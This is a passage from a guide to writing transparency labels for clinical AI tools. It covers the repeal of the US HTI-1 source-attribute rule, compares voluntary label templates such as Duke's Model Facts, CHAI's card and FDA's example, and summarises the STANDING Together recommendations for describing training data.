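| Details and output | 4 | Developer's name and contact details; funder of the technical work; the value the tool produces; whether that output is a prediction, a classification, a recommendation or something else | No |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use; intended patients; intended users; intended role in the decision (for example, to inform, augment or replace clinical management) | No |
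| Uses to avoid | 2 | Tasks, situations or populations for which users should be cautious; known risks, limitations, and unsuitable settings and uses | No |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Inclusion and exclusion criteria that shaped the training data; which of nine patient characteristics the tool uses as inputs; demographic representativeness on those characteristics; relevance of the training data to the setting where hospitals will use the tool | No |
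| Fairness in development | 2 | The developer's approach to making the output fair; its methods for managing, reducing or eliminating bias | No |
| External validation process | 4 | The outside data source or clinical setting for the test; who ran the test; demographic representativeness of the outside data; how the test worked | Yes, all four |
| Performance figures | 5 | Validity and fairness on test data from the same source as the training data; validity and fairness on data from elsewhere; references to studies of the tool's effect on outcomes such as deaths or length of stay | Only for the outside data and the outcome studies |
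| Ongoing maintenance | 4 | How, and how often, anyone monitors validity; validity on local data; how, and how often, anyone monitors fairness; fairness on local data | Only for the two results on local data |
| Updates | 2 | How, and how often, the developer updates the tool; how often it corrects performance after finding a problem with validity or fairness | Yes, both |

The nine characteristics are date of birth, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, language, race, ethnicity, health status assessments and social determinants of health (such as housing or access to transport). Developers had to describe representativeness for at least the characteristics that their tool used as inputs. A developer whose model used age and sex, but not race, could comply without describing the racial mix of its patients.

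Suppose a vendor trained a readmission score on adults from five city hospitals and excluded patients discharged to nursing homes. The rule would have required the vendor to disclose that exclusion, list which of the nine characteristics the score used, and explain how relevant the city records were to other settings. If the vendor had never tested the score elsewhere, it could have marked the external validation items "not available". A rural hospital reading that label would learn that the only performance figures came from the vendor's own data, which is a good reason to test the score locally before turning it on.

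### The duty to manage risk

HTI-1 also required developers to manage the risks of each predictive tool they supplied. They had to analyse possible harms related to validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. They then had to reduce the risks they found and keep policies on governance, including how they acquired, managed and used data.

Only users inside a customer's system could see the source attributes, but developers had to post a summary of their risk management at a public web link. From January 2025, developers also had to keep reviewing the attributes and their risk practices, and update them when necessary. A hospital could so expect the label to change when the tool changed, at least for tools that came with its record software.

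### What the rule left out

HTI-1 set no minimum level of performance, so a tool that ranked patients barely better than chance could comply if its developer reported this accurately. The rule also did not specify metrics. "Validity" could mean an AUROC, sensitivity at one threshold or something else, and "fairness" could mean any comparison between groups that the developer chose. As a result, two readmission scores could both comply with figures that were not comparable.

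The 31 attributes don't include sample sizes, confidence intervals, the reference standard or the moment at which the tool makes its prediction. The last two account for most of the gap between Epic's figures for its first sepsis model and Michigan's. A label would have met the HTI-1 requirement on performance figures with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 and a fairness measure on the developer's own data, and "not available" for outside data and outcome studies. A writer who starts from the 31 attributes should therefore add the missing items from FDA's draft list, along with the time of prediction.

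The criterion did not require anyone other than the developer to check the figures, or hospitals to read them.

### The proposal and the final rule

ONC proposed repealing the label on 29 December 2025, less than a year after the criterion took effect. The plan went well beyond AI. It would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and revised seven, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), and the public had until 27 February 2026 to comment. The decision support criterion was among the seven. ONC's fact sheet, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, described this change as a way to "fully remove" the requirements for AI model cards, ONC's name for the source attributes.

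The final rule was narrower than the proposal but still removed the label. ONC removed 14 criteria, revised seven and kept 39 unchanged. It also postponed its proposed changes to the information-blocking rules, which forbid vendors and others from obstructing the exchange of patient data. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, described ONC as having "significantly scaled back" its approach.

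*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists the changes to decision support by paragraph. ONC deleted the source attributes and users' access to them, the risk management duty, and the duty to keep the attributes and risk management practices up to date. The deleted paragraphs also contained the 13 items for evidence-based interventions, so a vendor that supplies guideline reminders should check the amended regulation before dropping those items.

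ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, except for a few amendments that start on 1 January 2027. Searching the text only for "AI" may miss passages that use "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for it.

The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health record software, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted some of its recommendations and was still evaluating the rule. It did not mention the label. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), an essay on the final rule, reports that most commenters on the label opposed its removal. According to the essay, ONC acknowledged that transparency had value but gave three reasons for going ahead: clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety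 of algorithms was a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

### Whether anyone used the attributes

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made the fullest public objection on the last day for comments. In his letter (California Department of Justice, 2026), he quotes the proposal's reasoning and answers it point by point. ONC had written that "most clinical users lack the time or technical background" to engage with source attributes. It had also found no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one, and no published research showing that the attributes had helped organisations evaluate or use AI.

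This is weak evidence of low use. HTI-1 did not require vendors to count how often people opened the attributes, so the lack of public figures partly results from how ONC wrote the rule. The proposal also appeared in the criterion's first year, which left little time to study the criterion. Still, ONC had a reason to doubt the benefits, because nobody had yet shown that the savings predicted in its own HTI-1 analysis existed.

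Bonta's evidence that hospitals wanted the information comes from an inquiry his office began in August 2022, more than two years before vendors had to supply source attributes. The inquiry concerned how hospitals deal with racial and ethnic disparities in commercial decision tools. Many hospitals replied that they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally had little insight into the vendor's modelling and said that important information was often proprietary. Because of its timing, the inquiry is better evidence that hospitals needed this kind of information than that these 31 items met the need. It also suggests that disclosure would not have been enough, since some hospitals had removed race from a tool's inputs or stripped identifying details from the data, and none of these reported checking the effect on bias.

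Bonta also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a partnership of health systems and technology companies. The survey collected more than 150 responses from coalition members in March 2025, and about 90% rated AI transparency as important. Coalition members are likely to value transparency more than the average hospital does, and those who rate it as important may not read the labels. Neither the survey nor ONC's statements in the letter show how completely vendors filled in the attributes or how often they answered "not available".

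Nonalgorithmic accepts ONC's point that few clinicians read the label at the bedside, but argues that its main readers were always a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. They could ask for the label before a tool went live and later compare the tool's results with what the vendor had promised. Some public comments made the same argument.

The regulation supports this reading. It required the software to give "a limited set of identified users" access to the attributes, but it did not require a display beside each alert. Pennic described the attributes as something vendors had to display to clinicians at the point of care, which goes further than the text. A purchasing committee may need to open a label only once, when it decides whether to adopt a tool, so infrequent use would not show that the label had failed. But ONC's claim covered administrators as well as doctors and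 nurses, and the label's defenders had no usage figures for committees either. Experiments have tested the separate question of whether a label changes what clinicians do (see "Writing limits and warnings, and testing whether readers act on them").

### Cost and competition

HHS estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion. According to Pennic, this is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year indefinitely from 2027, discounted at 7% a year. The estimate covers the whole rule, including the 14 criteria unrelated to the label, so it does not isolate the cost of the source attributes.

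In the proposal, ONC (2025) reported that vendors objected more specifically to having to let hospitals select predictive tools that used any item in a federal standard for patient data. The vendors called this requirement burdensome, costly and of questionable value. ONC agreed that some items, such as telephone numbers, were unlikely to help a prediction. The cost comes from connecting data to tools, so ONC could have dropped this requirement without changing the label.

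Bonta argued that ONC had considered developers' costs and overlooked the burden on hospitals. Under HTI-1, a vendor wrote one description for all its customers. Without the rule, each hospital that wants the same facts has to request them, and small hospitals have the least leverage with vendors. ONC's savings figure covers developers' compliance, so it is weak evidence of whether the health system as a whole will spend less.

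Certified vendors also complained that other companies selling similar AI did not have to provide labels, a difference they called "unacceptable". The complaint was fair, but ONC could not extend the duty to those companies, because its programme binds only companies that seek certification. Bonta replied that certification is a mark of trust and influences the whole industry, and that ONC should not set its standard by the "lowest common denominator". Repeal treats vendors more equally, but hospitals will no longer be guaranteed labels with their record software.

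ONC expected lighter regulation to encourage innovation, while Bonta expected labels to encourage it by making validation results easier to share and giving hospitals more reason to trust the products. Neither provided measurements to support the prediction.

### Presidential policy and other agencies' authority

Part of the case for repeal was political. When ONC adopted the criterion, it cited two of President Biden's executive orders, one on racial equity and one on AI. President Trump revoked both on 20 January 2025. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* lists alignment with the White House's deregulatory policy on AI and the lack of demonstrated clinical utility among ONC's reasons. Bonta replied that a presidential directive alone cannot justify a rule, and cited two court decisions from 2024 and 2025. If anyone challenges HTI-5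 in court, ONC will probably have to defend its other reasons, so the thin evidence on use and cost matters more.

ONC's argument that other agencies are responsible for algorithm safety is strongest for tools that FDA reviews as medical devices. But FDA does not review many of the tools in health records, because they qualify for the decision support exemption or have no medical purpose.

One of the letter's examples is an algorithm in which the University of California, San Francisco reported bias. It predicted which patients would miss appointments so that clinics could double-book their slots, and patients from poor and marginalised groups were double-booked more often than others. FDA would have little reason to review scheduling software of this kind, but HTI-1 would have required a label if a record vendor had supplied it. The label would have described the vendor's approach to fairness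 and given a fairness figure from the vendor's own test data.

Nonalgorithmic concludes that the remaining federal minimum for tools outside device law is the nondiscrimination rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. The rule requires health care providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs. HTI-1 required vendors to supply most of this information. After the repeal, hospitals still have to make these efforts, but they no longer have a guaranteed source for the information (see "Enforcing disclosure").

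However, a list of inputs is not enough to find bias. The letter also describes a 2019 study in *Science* of an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm treated high health care costs as a sign of medical need. Black patients had less access to care and therefore lower costs, so it underestimated how ill they were. Race was not an input, so a label listing the inputs could have wrongly reassured a hospital. A more useful label would have stated plainly that the algorithm predicted costs, and included a fairness test that compared how ill patients with the same score were.

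### What vendors and hospitals can do now

Until 28 December, vendors of certified software must still provide the attributes and manage the risks of their predictive tools. After that they may continue, and they already have the text for the attributes. A hospital that relies on the attributes should save a copy of them for every tool it runs, with the version number and date, because a software update could remove the screens that show them.

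Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into contracts for new purchases and to require them again with each model update. No federal certification rule will require vendors to keep monitoring their tools after that date, so the essay also recommends that hospitals monitor performance themselves and record the alerts their clinicians override. The list is still useful as a checklist if hospitals also ask for the items it lacks: the reference standard, the number of patients, the confidence intervals and the time of prediction. Several voluntary templates already follow the HTI-1 list (see "Choosing a template").

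## Choosing a template

Every published template for a medical AI label is voluntary. None has fields for all four items that HTI-1, the expiring US rule for health record tools, left out: the reference standard, the number of patients, the confidence intervals and the time of prediction. A writer must therefore add fields to any template, and the best one to start from depends on the label's reader. Duke University's Model Facts suits a clinician who has just received an alert. The card from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) suits a purchasing committee, and the example card in FDA's draft guidance suits a regulator's public summary.

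### Duke's Model Facts

A team of developers, clinicians and regulatory experts designed the one-page Model Facts label, which Sendak and colleagues published in March 2020. Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* describes it as the first AI product label in health care. The Duke team first filled it in for Sepsis Watch, a sepsis prediction model. The label has seven parts: the model's name, hospital ("locale") and version; a summary; how the model calculates its score; validation and performance; uses and directions; warnings; and other information. It links to publications for detail that does not fit on the page.

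Sendak and colleagues included the locale field because they wanted clinicians to judge a model by local figures, much as hospitals choose antibiotics partly from data on which drugs still work against the bacteria in their area. They accepted that a new label would have gaps, since a hospital may start using a model before anyone has tested it elsewhere. They described the label as a starting point for criticism, not something to adopt at once. They also left open where a clinician would find the label if the alert arrived as a text message that gave no sign a model was involved.

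Version 2 of the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Model Facts* template adds fields for the 31 source attributes in HTI-1. The blank form has 51 text fields and a table of 36 cells, so a completed one is unlikely to fit on one page. Two fields, "time of prediction" and "outcome definition", cover the facts that explained most of the gap between Epic's and Michigan's figures for Epic's first sepsis model.

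The table reports the model's performance on the training cohort, three local cohorts (retrospective, temporal and prospective), an external cohort and the target population, with one row for each. In each row, the hospital enters the prevalence, the AUROC, the positive predictive value at a sensitivity of 60%, and the sensitivity at a positive predictive value of 20%. Because the columns are fixed, a committee can compare two products directly. The figures would still differ between hospitals, as they did for the second Epic sepsis model.

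The table has no columns for the number of patients or the confidence interval, and no rows for patient groups. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation states that version 2 includes all the data elements HTI-1 required, but the form has no field named for the demographic make-up of the training data or for a fairness figure from the test data. A writer has to fit the demographics into the line on training data and the fairness figure into the section on fairness. That section also refers to eight numbered "key decision points" that the form does not define.

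### MINIMAR and MI-CLAIM

Two lists from 2020 set out the minimum that researchers should report about a clinical model. Both are for scientific papers, but a label writer can use them to check whether the study behind a product contains the facts the label needs.

MINIMAR, short for minimum information for medical AI reporting, came from researchers at Stanford. It has four groups of items:

- the study population and setting, including the data source and how the researchers selected patients
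- the patients' age, sex, race, ethnicity and socioeconomic status
- the model, including its task, its intended user, its inputs, the reference standard and the handling of missing data
- the evaluation, including internal and external validation

Its list of demographic items is short and explicit, so an omission is easy to spot.

MI-CLAIM (minimum information about clinical AI modelling) has a checklist of 18 items in five parts, plus a sixth part on sharing code. Its designers wanted to let readers judge a model's clinical impact, including its fairness, and let other teams reproduce the model's development. Authors who use it define the clinical problem, compare the model with the best current method, and show that their patients represent real clinical settings. They also name any important patient groups in advance and report results for each group in the same table format as the main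 results.

MI-CLAIM is strictest on the separation of data. Researchers set aside test cases at the start and use them once, on the final model. They have to document how they kept information from those cases out of every earlier step, and cross-validation, which reuses the training data in rotation, does not count as a substitute. They also examine the model with at least two techniques, such as maps of the parts of an image that influenced the result. For a model that sorts patients into classes, they describe the cases behind its five most confident correct predictions, its five most confident errors and its five least confident predictions. The confident errors would be useful for writing a label's warnings.

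Neither list includes warnings, funding, monitoring after sale or a version number. These matter less in a paper, which describes a model at one moment.

### CHAI's Applied Model Card

CHAI (2024) designed its card for a product in a particular use, not for a general-purpose model. The vendor fills in the card, or the hospital does if it built the tool itself. Hospitals use the card when buying products and keeping track of the ones they run. The working group included staff from hospitals, Microsoft, Amazon, the record software company Oracle and several AI companies. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Coalition Proposes ‘Nutrition Label’ for Health AI* (2024), CHAI started from the HTI-1 requirements and then asked clinicians, data managers and developers what else to include.

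CHAI's blank *Applied Model Card Template* (2024) is about a page long. It begins with the product's identity, a summary, directions for use and warnings. The "Trust Ingredients" section covers the inputs, the development data, the approach to bias, maintenance, security, funding and the people consulted during design. The "Key Metrics" section has three columns: usefulness and efficacy, fairness, and safety. For each, the developer states the goal of the measurement, the result, an interpretation, the type of test, the test data and the validation process. The last section lists studies, reimbursement status and whether the developer recommends telling patients or asking for their consent.

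Much of the card's value is in its instructions, which turn short headings into specific requests. Under "Development data characterization", for example, CHAI asks for the criteria for including patients' data in the training set and for the make-up of that set by the nine patient characteristics in HTI-1. Many instructions cite the HTI-1 paragraph they satisfy. ONC deletes those paragraphs on 28 December 2026, so the citations will then be obsolete, but the requests will still make sense.

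The imaging company Aidoc filled in the first card, for a product that alerts specialists to suspected bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans so that they can read those scans first. An Aidoc employee was in CHAI's working group. Filling in the card took Aidoc three to four hours, using documents it had already sent to FDA, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source*. The completed card is about five pages long.

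Aidoc's *BriefCase-Triage for Intracranial Hemorrhage (ICH)* explains intended use well, naming the specialists who should receive alerts and stating that the preview image is not for diagnosis. It also clearly describes the main test, which used 220 scans from five US sites and found a sensitivity of 96.15% (95% confidence interval 90.44% to 98.94%) and a specificity of 94.83% (89.08% to 98.08%). These percentages correspond to four missed scans out of 104 with bleeding and six false alarms out of 116 without.

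The fairness column is much weaker. Aidoc reports no statistically significant interaction between performance and age, gender or location, but gives no figures for any group. With only four missed cases, a test was unlikely to find a difference. If 52 of the 104 patients with bleeding were women and all four missed cases were among them, sensitivity would be 92% in women and 100% in men. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, would still give a p-value of about 0.12, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Aidoc had no data on race for the test patients.

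In the safety column, Aidoc reports that an alert took 33.5 seconds on average, against 267.6 seconds for an earlier device. This figure measures speed, and Aidoc calculated it only from cases that the software had flagged correctly. For a triage tool, missed scans are a more important safety concern, because a radiologist may reach them later than the flagged ones.

The card also shows why a label needs its own date. When CHAI presented the card in October 2024, Fierce Healthcare reported that the training images came from the United States and central Europe and mostly dated from 2021 and 2022. In the copy on CHAI's website, Aidoc lists a much wider set of regions, including Latin America and the Middle East, and gives the image dates only as 2015 to 2022. CHAI's form has a field for the product's release date but not for the card's own date, so a reader who finds both descriptions cannot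 tell from the card when Aidoc changed it.

### The card's current version and its users

CHAI's card is still a draft. The organisation published version 0.1 in November 2024, took comments until 22 January 2025 and put an open-source version on GitHub. Two years after the first version, CHAI's *Applied Model Card* page still labelled the card a "draft release" and gave the Aidoc card as the completed example.

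Nobody has published a count of the card's users. The usual figure, 36, is the number of organisations that backed the card. CHAI's *Health AI “Nutrition Label” Advances* (2025) lists them as 12 health systems, 19 vendors and 5 supporters such as the American Heart Association. CHAI's current page also lists 36, with one change of name. Orr-Ewing (2025), CHAI's director of strategy and policy, says CHAI has more than 200 health system members. Backing the card does not mean that a hospital requires it from vendors, or that a vendor has completed one.

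Two projects could increase use of CHAI's card. One is a public registry of completed cards, which CHAI announced in February 2025. Developers can add a card without joining CHAI or paying a fee, Healthcare Dive reported. The other is a guide for marking data that AI has produced or changed, which is being developed by HL7, the organisation that sets standards for exchanging health data. CHAI (2026) reports that the guide incorporates its card. A hospital's software could then trace an entry in a patient's record to the card of the model behind it. By January 2026, HL7 members had voted on the guide, and it was under revision.

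A company should check the licence before using a template. CHAI forbids commercial use and altered versions of its blank template, but allows commercial use of the full documentation if it is unaltered. Duke allows both for Model Facts, if the user credits the 2020 paper. A hospital that wants to add its own fields is safer using Model Facts, or CHAI's open-source version after reading its terms on GitHub.

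### The example card in FDA's draft guidance

FDA's example is the closest thing to an official layout, though FDA writes that it "should not be considered a template". The agency based the order and format on research with users and intended them for non-technical readers. It recommends a digital card with sections that readers can open as needed, because research found this easier to digest. The public summary of a cleared device is a PDF, so it lacks this feature.

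The example has six parts: device information, regulatory status, description, performance and limitations, risk management, and development. Its statistical fields are more demanding than CHAI's, calling for 95% confidence intervals, the sample size, the reference standard and the reproducibility of the output. Makers should also list known gaps in the data and known circumstances in which the input will not match the development data. Under risk management, they explain how a hospital can test the product on its own patients before relying on it.

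FDA also supplies a completed card, about three pages long, for an invented product that screens for "Disease X" from an electrocardiogram. The fictional maker trained the model on 30,000 patients from two hospital networks and tested it on 25,000 patients from five health systems. In the test, sensitivity was 84% and positive predictive value was 55.3%. Before using the model for all its patients, a hospital runs it for a month and measures the model's performance on some of them. After that, the software recalculates its own performance every six months and emails the hospital and the maker if the result is out of range. Two of the card's headings, on computing resources and software quality, are blank.

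A hospital that received only the completed card would not see the results by patient group, which the surrounding summary gives in tables by race, age, hospital and electrocardiogram machine. It would also miss the most readable passage in the appendix, the summary's statement that among 1,000 patients the device would correctly identify 168 with the disease and wrongly flag 136 without it.

The card's one caution about patient groups also concerns the wrong group. FDA has the maker warn that only 10% of participants were under 40, so performance in this group may not be fully characterised. But that 10% is 2,500 people, while Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients made up 0.3%, or 75 people. If a fifth of those 75 had the disease, their sensitivity figure would be based on about 15 patients. The example is fictional, and FDA left placeholders for confidence intervals, but a maker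 who copies the pattern could make the same mistake in a real card.

### Gerke's eleven types of information and front-of-package labels

Gerke (2023), in *“Nutrition Facts Labels” for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices*, a law review article, proposes contents for a standard that FDA could adopt. The label would be one page long, with an eye-catching design like the nutrition panel on food, and would cover eleven types of information:

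1. identifiers, such as the product name, version and FDA submission number
2. the type of model, including whether a user can see how it reaches a result
3. characteristics, such as whether the device needs a prescription
4. indications for use, with benefits and target population
5. validation and performance
6. the datasets
7. preparation before use, such as a local test or user training
8. limitations, warnings and precautions
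9. alternative choices
10. privacy and security
11. additional information, including contact details and the date of the last update

The fifth item would list the results at every site and state whether the studies were retrospective or prospective. Gerke cites research showing that models tested at a single site may do worse elsewhere. The sixth would cover training, validation and test data. A writer should rename the "validation data" in the sixth item, because Gerke uses the term for tuning data, while the fifth item's heading uses "validation" for the results that users will rely on.

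None of the other templates includes alternative choices. Gerke expects makers to resist naming competitors, and suggests linking instead to FDA's website, where the summary of a cleared device names the earlier device the maker compared it with. This would be of little help to most readers, because a clinician's real alternative to an AI tool is often a blood test or a colleague's opinion.

The label would address the product's main users, because Gerke thinks a separate label for every audience is unrealistic. The instructions for use would give the details. The label would appear as soon as a user opens the software, and the maker would update it continuously if the algorithm keeps learning after sale. Gerke also warns that a label should not excuse a badly built product, and she thinks FDA should generally refuse a device that was not trained on diverse data, even if the label discloses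 this.

Gerke (2025), in *A Comprehensive Labeling Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)-Based Medical Devices* (Emory Law Journal), calls the full panel an "AI Facts" label and adds a front-of-package label, like the simple marks some countries put on food packets, to give a quick impression before anyone reads the panel. Gerke also proposes labelling requirements for AI-generated content and an app based on the front labels.

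A front label would suit someone with a few seconds to read at the bedside better than any of the forms above, but it would depend on agreement about what counts as good. Food regulators can compare salt or sugar with a recommended daily amount, whereas a sensitivity of 85% may be excellent for one condition and dangerous for another. The mark could mislead even within one condition. The second Epic sepsis model looked much better when researchers evaluated it by hospital stay than by hourly prediction, so the choice of method could decide which mark it received.

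### The templates compared

The table covers both versions of Model Facts and notes where only version 2 has a field.

| Field | Model Facts | MINIMAR | MI-CLAIM | CHAI card | FDA example | Gerke's eleven types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Yes | Task and intended user | Clinical problem and workflow | Yes, with workflow and users | Yes, with degree of automation | Yes, with target population |
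| Training population | Place and period; version 2 adds selection criteria | Five demographic items | Cohort characteristics, no fixed list | Selection criteria and nine characteristics | Sources, sample size, representativeness | Sources and diversity, where possible |
| Subgroup performance | No figures; version 2 has text on fairness | No | Yes, for groups named in advance | Fairness column | No; tables are outside the completed card | By site, not by patient group |
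| External testing | Yes; version 2 also names the tester | Yes | Preferred, not required | Yes, with the tester's name | Only through the sources of test data | Results at every site |
| Warnings | Yes, including when to stop using the tool | No | No | Yes | Risks, limitations and known failures | Yes |
| Funding | Version 2 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Monitoring | Version 2: six fields | No | No | Yes | Yes | Only a caution for algorithms that keep learning |
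| Date and version | Approval date, last update, version | No | No | Product's date and version, not the card's | Product's date and version | Version, clearance date, label's last update |

Every template covers intended use and overall performance. They differ most on results by patient group, which only MI-CLAIM and CHAI treat as a separate item. Aidoc's card shows that a maker can put very little there. Funding appears only in the two templates that follow HTI-1, which suggests their designers included it because the rule did.

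Neither FDA's example nor version 2 of Model Facts has all four items missing from HTI-1. FDA's example has the reference standard, sample size and confidence intervals, but no field for the time of prediction. Version 2 has the time of prediction and the outcome definition, but not the sample size or confidence intervals. A writer can get all four by starting from version 2 and adding columns for sample size and confidence intervals to its table, then a row for each important patient group. The next two sections explain how to fill in those fields.

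### Which template suits which reader

A clinician responding to an alert needs to know the tool's purpose, what the score means, how likely the alert is to be right and the reasons to ignore it. The 2020 version of Model Facts comes closest to providing this, with its directions and warnings on a single page. Version 2 is a better record, but it is less useful at the bedside because its fields on funding, fairness procedures and updating criteria do not help a clinician make decisions such as whether to order a blood test.

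A purchasing committee can start with CHAI's card, which covers security, regulatory status and third-party components as well as performance, and so addresses questions from radiologists, lawyers and IT staff. The committee should also ask the vendor for the subgroup figures behind the fairness column. It should fill in the monitoring fields from version 2 of Model Facts on its own, since a vendor cannot know who in the hospital will check the tool. CHAI states that the card does not replace independent testing. It recommends that hospitals ask for a new card every year and that vendors issue one after changes such as a new training population or a different underlying model.

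For a regulator in the United States, the FDA example is the obvious format, provided that the label keeps the group results. MI-CLAIM is a useful second check because it covers questions that matter to a reviewer but not to a clinician, such as whether the developers had information from the test cases before testing.

One page cannot serve all three readers. In FDA's example, the summary of the Disease X product reports sensitivity and positive predictive value for 21 groups. That is 42 results, or 126 numbers with the upper and lower confidence limits that FDA recommends. A committee whose hospital uses machine B needs the row for that machine, and a regulator needs to check every group for weak performance, but a clinician with one patient can use at most a few of the numbers. A page short enough for the clinician leaves out most of the 126 numbers, and adding them makes the clinician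 less likely to find the warning that matters.

The readers also need facts from different people. Only the maker can describe the training data, and only the hospital can report how the tool performs on its own patients and which threshold it has set. If staff write a bedside page, a buyer's card and a public summary separately, the documents can end up with different figures. It is more practical to draw all three from one full record and give them the same version number and date. FDA's expandable sections and Gerke's pairing of a label with longer instructions are both ways of doing this.

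### Vague answers in free-text fields

A free-text field accepts almost any answer, so a maker can complete a template and still tell the reader very little. Aidoc answered "None" under known biases, although it had no data on race and so could not know whether the software performs equally well across racial groups. "Not measured by race" would have been accurate. Aidoc refers readers to its user guide for further risks and warnings, which customers reach through a login page. The company describes its training data as diverse but gives no proportions, and says the exact size of its training datasets is proprietary.

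These answers came from a company that volunteered to go first and had FDA clearance documents to copy from, so a less prepared vendor may well do worse. CHAI's aim also allows such answers because, according to Orr-Ewing, vendors share as much as possible "without compromising IP" (intellectual property), and the vendor decides where that limit lies.

Each template has some defence against poor entries. CHAI relies on its instructions and on separate boxes for the result and its interpretation. It also defines four types of test: internal, external, local and prospective. Aidoc wrote "retrospective, blinded, multicenter study" instead of choosing one, and CHAI published the card as its example. Software and people also check the registry for incomplete cards, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI creates central repository for AI model cards*. These checks will catch an empty field but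 may miss one filled in with "None".

The Duke template prevents vague answers by using a table in which each cell holds a number or is empty. However, the table's fixed columns suit some products and not others. A sensitivity of 60% may be reasonable for a sepsis alert that runs all day, but no hospital would want a detector for bleeding in the brain that missed 40% of cases. A writer who adapts the table should choose thresholds that fit the condition and state them before seeing the results.

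MINIMAR lists the specific demographic items to report, so label writers who follow it can't just call a training population "diverse". MI-CLAIM requires authors to give the page of the paper on which each item appears or explain why it is missing. Label writers could adapt this rule by linking each statement to its evidence. Under Gerke's proposal, makers would have to justify any group missing from their data. For example, a prostate cancer tool has a good reason to have no women in its training set.

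FDA's defence is the strongest for devices, because its reviewers can compare the card with the full file and ask for changes. In the Disease X example, the maker also set targets in advance, requiring the lower confidence limits to reach 75% for sensitivity and 50% for positive predictive value. Tools outside device law get no such review, so the buyer has to do this work. A committee can do much of it by sending back any card on which the vendor answers a question about patients or performance with neither a number nor a reason for not having one.

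## Describing the training data and the patients in it

The entry on training data should let a reader compare the patients whose data trained the model with the patients a hospital will use it on. FDA asks for more detail about the training patients in the submission file than it recommends for the label: the dates of data collection, the exclusion criteria, the number of patients with the condition and the equipment used. A maker that has been through FDA review has probably already recorded this information, so adding it to the label takes little work.

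### What the entry should state

| Item | What to state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Routine records, a trial, a screening programme or a public dataset | Trials turn away many patients whom hospitals treat |
| Sites | Number, region and type of hospital | City teaching hospitals and rural clinics see different patients |
| Dates | First and last month of collection | Tests, scanners and treatments change |
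| Sample size | Number of patients, not images or visits, with the tuning data counted separately | One patient may supply dozens of images |
| Inclusion and exclusion | Rules for choosing patients, and reasons for discarding records | The model learned nothing from people the maker left out |
| Age, sex, race and ethnicity | Counts as well as percentages, and the share unknown | A small percentage may be a handful of people |
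| The condition | Number of patients with and without it, by severity if possible | A model that learned from advanced disease may miss early disease |
| Equipment | Makes and models, with the number of patients on each | Images from different machines differ |
| Reference standard | The test or the clinicians behind each diagnosis | The model learns any errors in it |

FDA warns that if every patient with the disease was scanned on the same machine, a model may learn to recognise the machine instead of the disease. A reader can spot this problem only if the maker gives the number of sick and healthy patients for each machine, not just a total. Similarly, a model may learn to recognise the ruler that appears in many photographs of melanoma.

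When clinicians set the reference standard, FDA asks the maker to state in its submission how many there were, their qualifications, what information they had, whether they worked independently, how often they disagreed and how unclear cases were handled. A label can cover most of this in one sentence, such as "Two radiologists read each scan separately, and a third decided the 6% of cases on which they differed." A label for Epic's first sepsis model could have stated its use of billing codes in even fewer words.

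### The STANDING Together recommendations

The fullest guidance on describing health datasets comes from STANDING Together (Standards for Data Diversity, Inclusivity, and Generalisability), an international project coordinated by a team in Birmingham, England. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the project's 29 recommendations, 18 for people who compile datasets and 11 for people who use them to build or test AI.

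The project began in December 2021. The team reviewed existing standards, surveyed experts and drafted 30 items. It then ran a Delphi study, in which participants vote on proposals over several rounds and the organisers revise the wording between rounds. The first online round had 194 participants and the second had 106. In a third round, 71 people voted on one item that came from a public consultation. Twenty-six people then met for two days in June 2023 to discuss and vote on every item. An item needed 70% of the votes to stay in. They removed three items and added one.

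More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed in some way, among them patients, regulators and company staff. The online votes removed no items, because no item reached the required 75% of voters in favor of excluding it. The 26 people at the meeting made all the cuts. Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that tired respondents may have accepted most items without much thought. The team tried out the draft on datasets for COVID-19, heart failure and mammography, but did not test whether better documentation leads to fairer products.

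The recommendations ask for several things that FDA's label list does not mention:

- why someone created the dataset, who paid for it and what it should not be used for
- which groups are missing, and why
- whether patients reported their own race, sex and similar details or someone else assigned them
- how many entries read "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say"
- how much information is missing in each group, and whether anyone filled the gaps with estimates
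- whether measurements are less accurate in some groups, as with pulse oximeters, which overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin

People who use a dataset for a product should also decide in advance which groups might get worse results, and report where the data under-represent them. Alderman and colleagues avoided a fixed list of characteristics like the nine in HTI-1, because the relevant ones, such as caste, vary between countries. The label writer therefore has to choose the characteristics and justify the choice.

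The project calls for a short written reflection on each item instead of a yes or no. Eighteen reflections will not fit on a label, so a maker could publish them in a separate document and put on the label only those that would change a reader's decision. The project's most useful principle for a label is that the writer should report missing information as a limitation.

### FDA's heart-trace example

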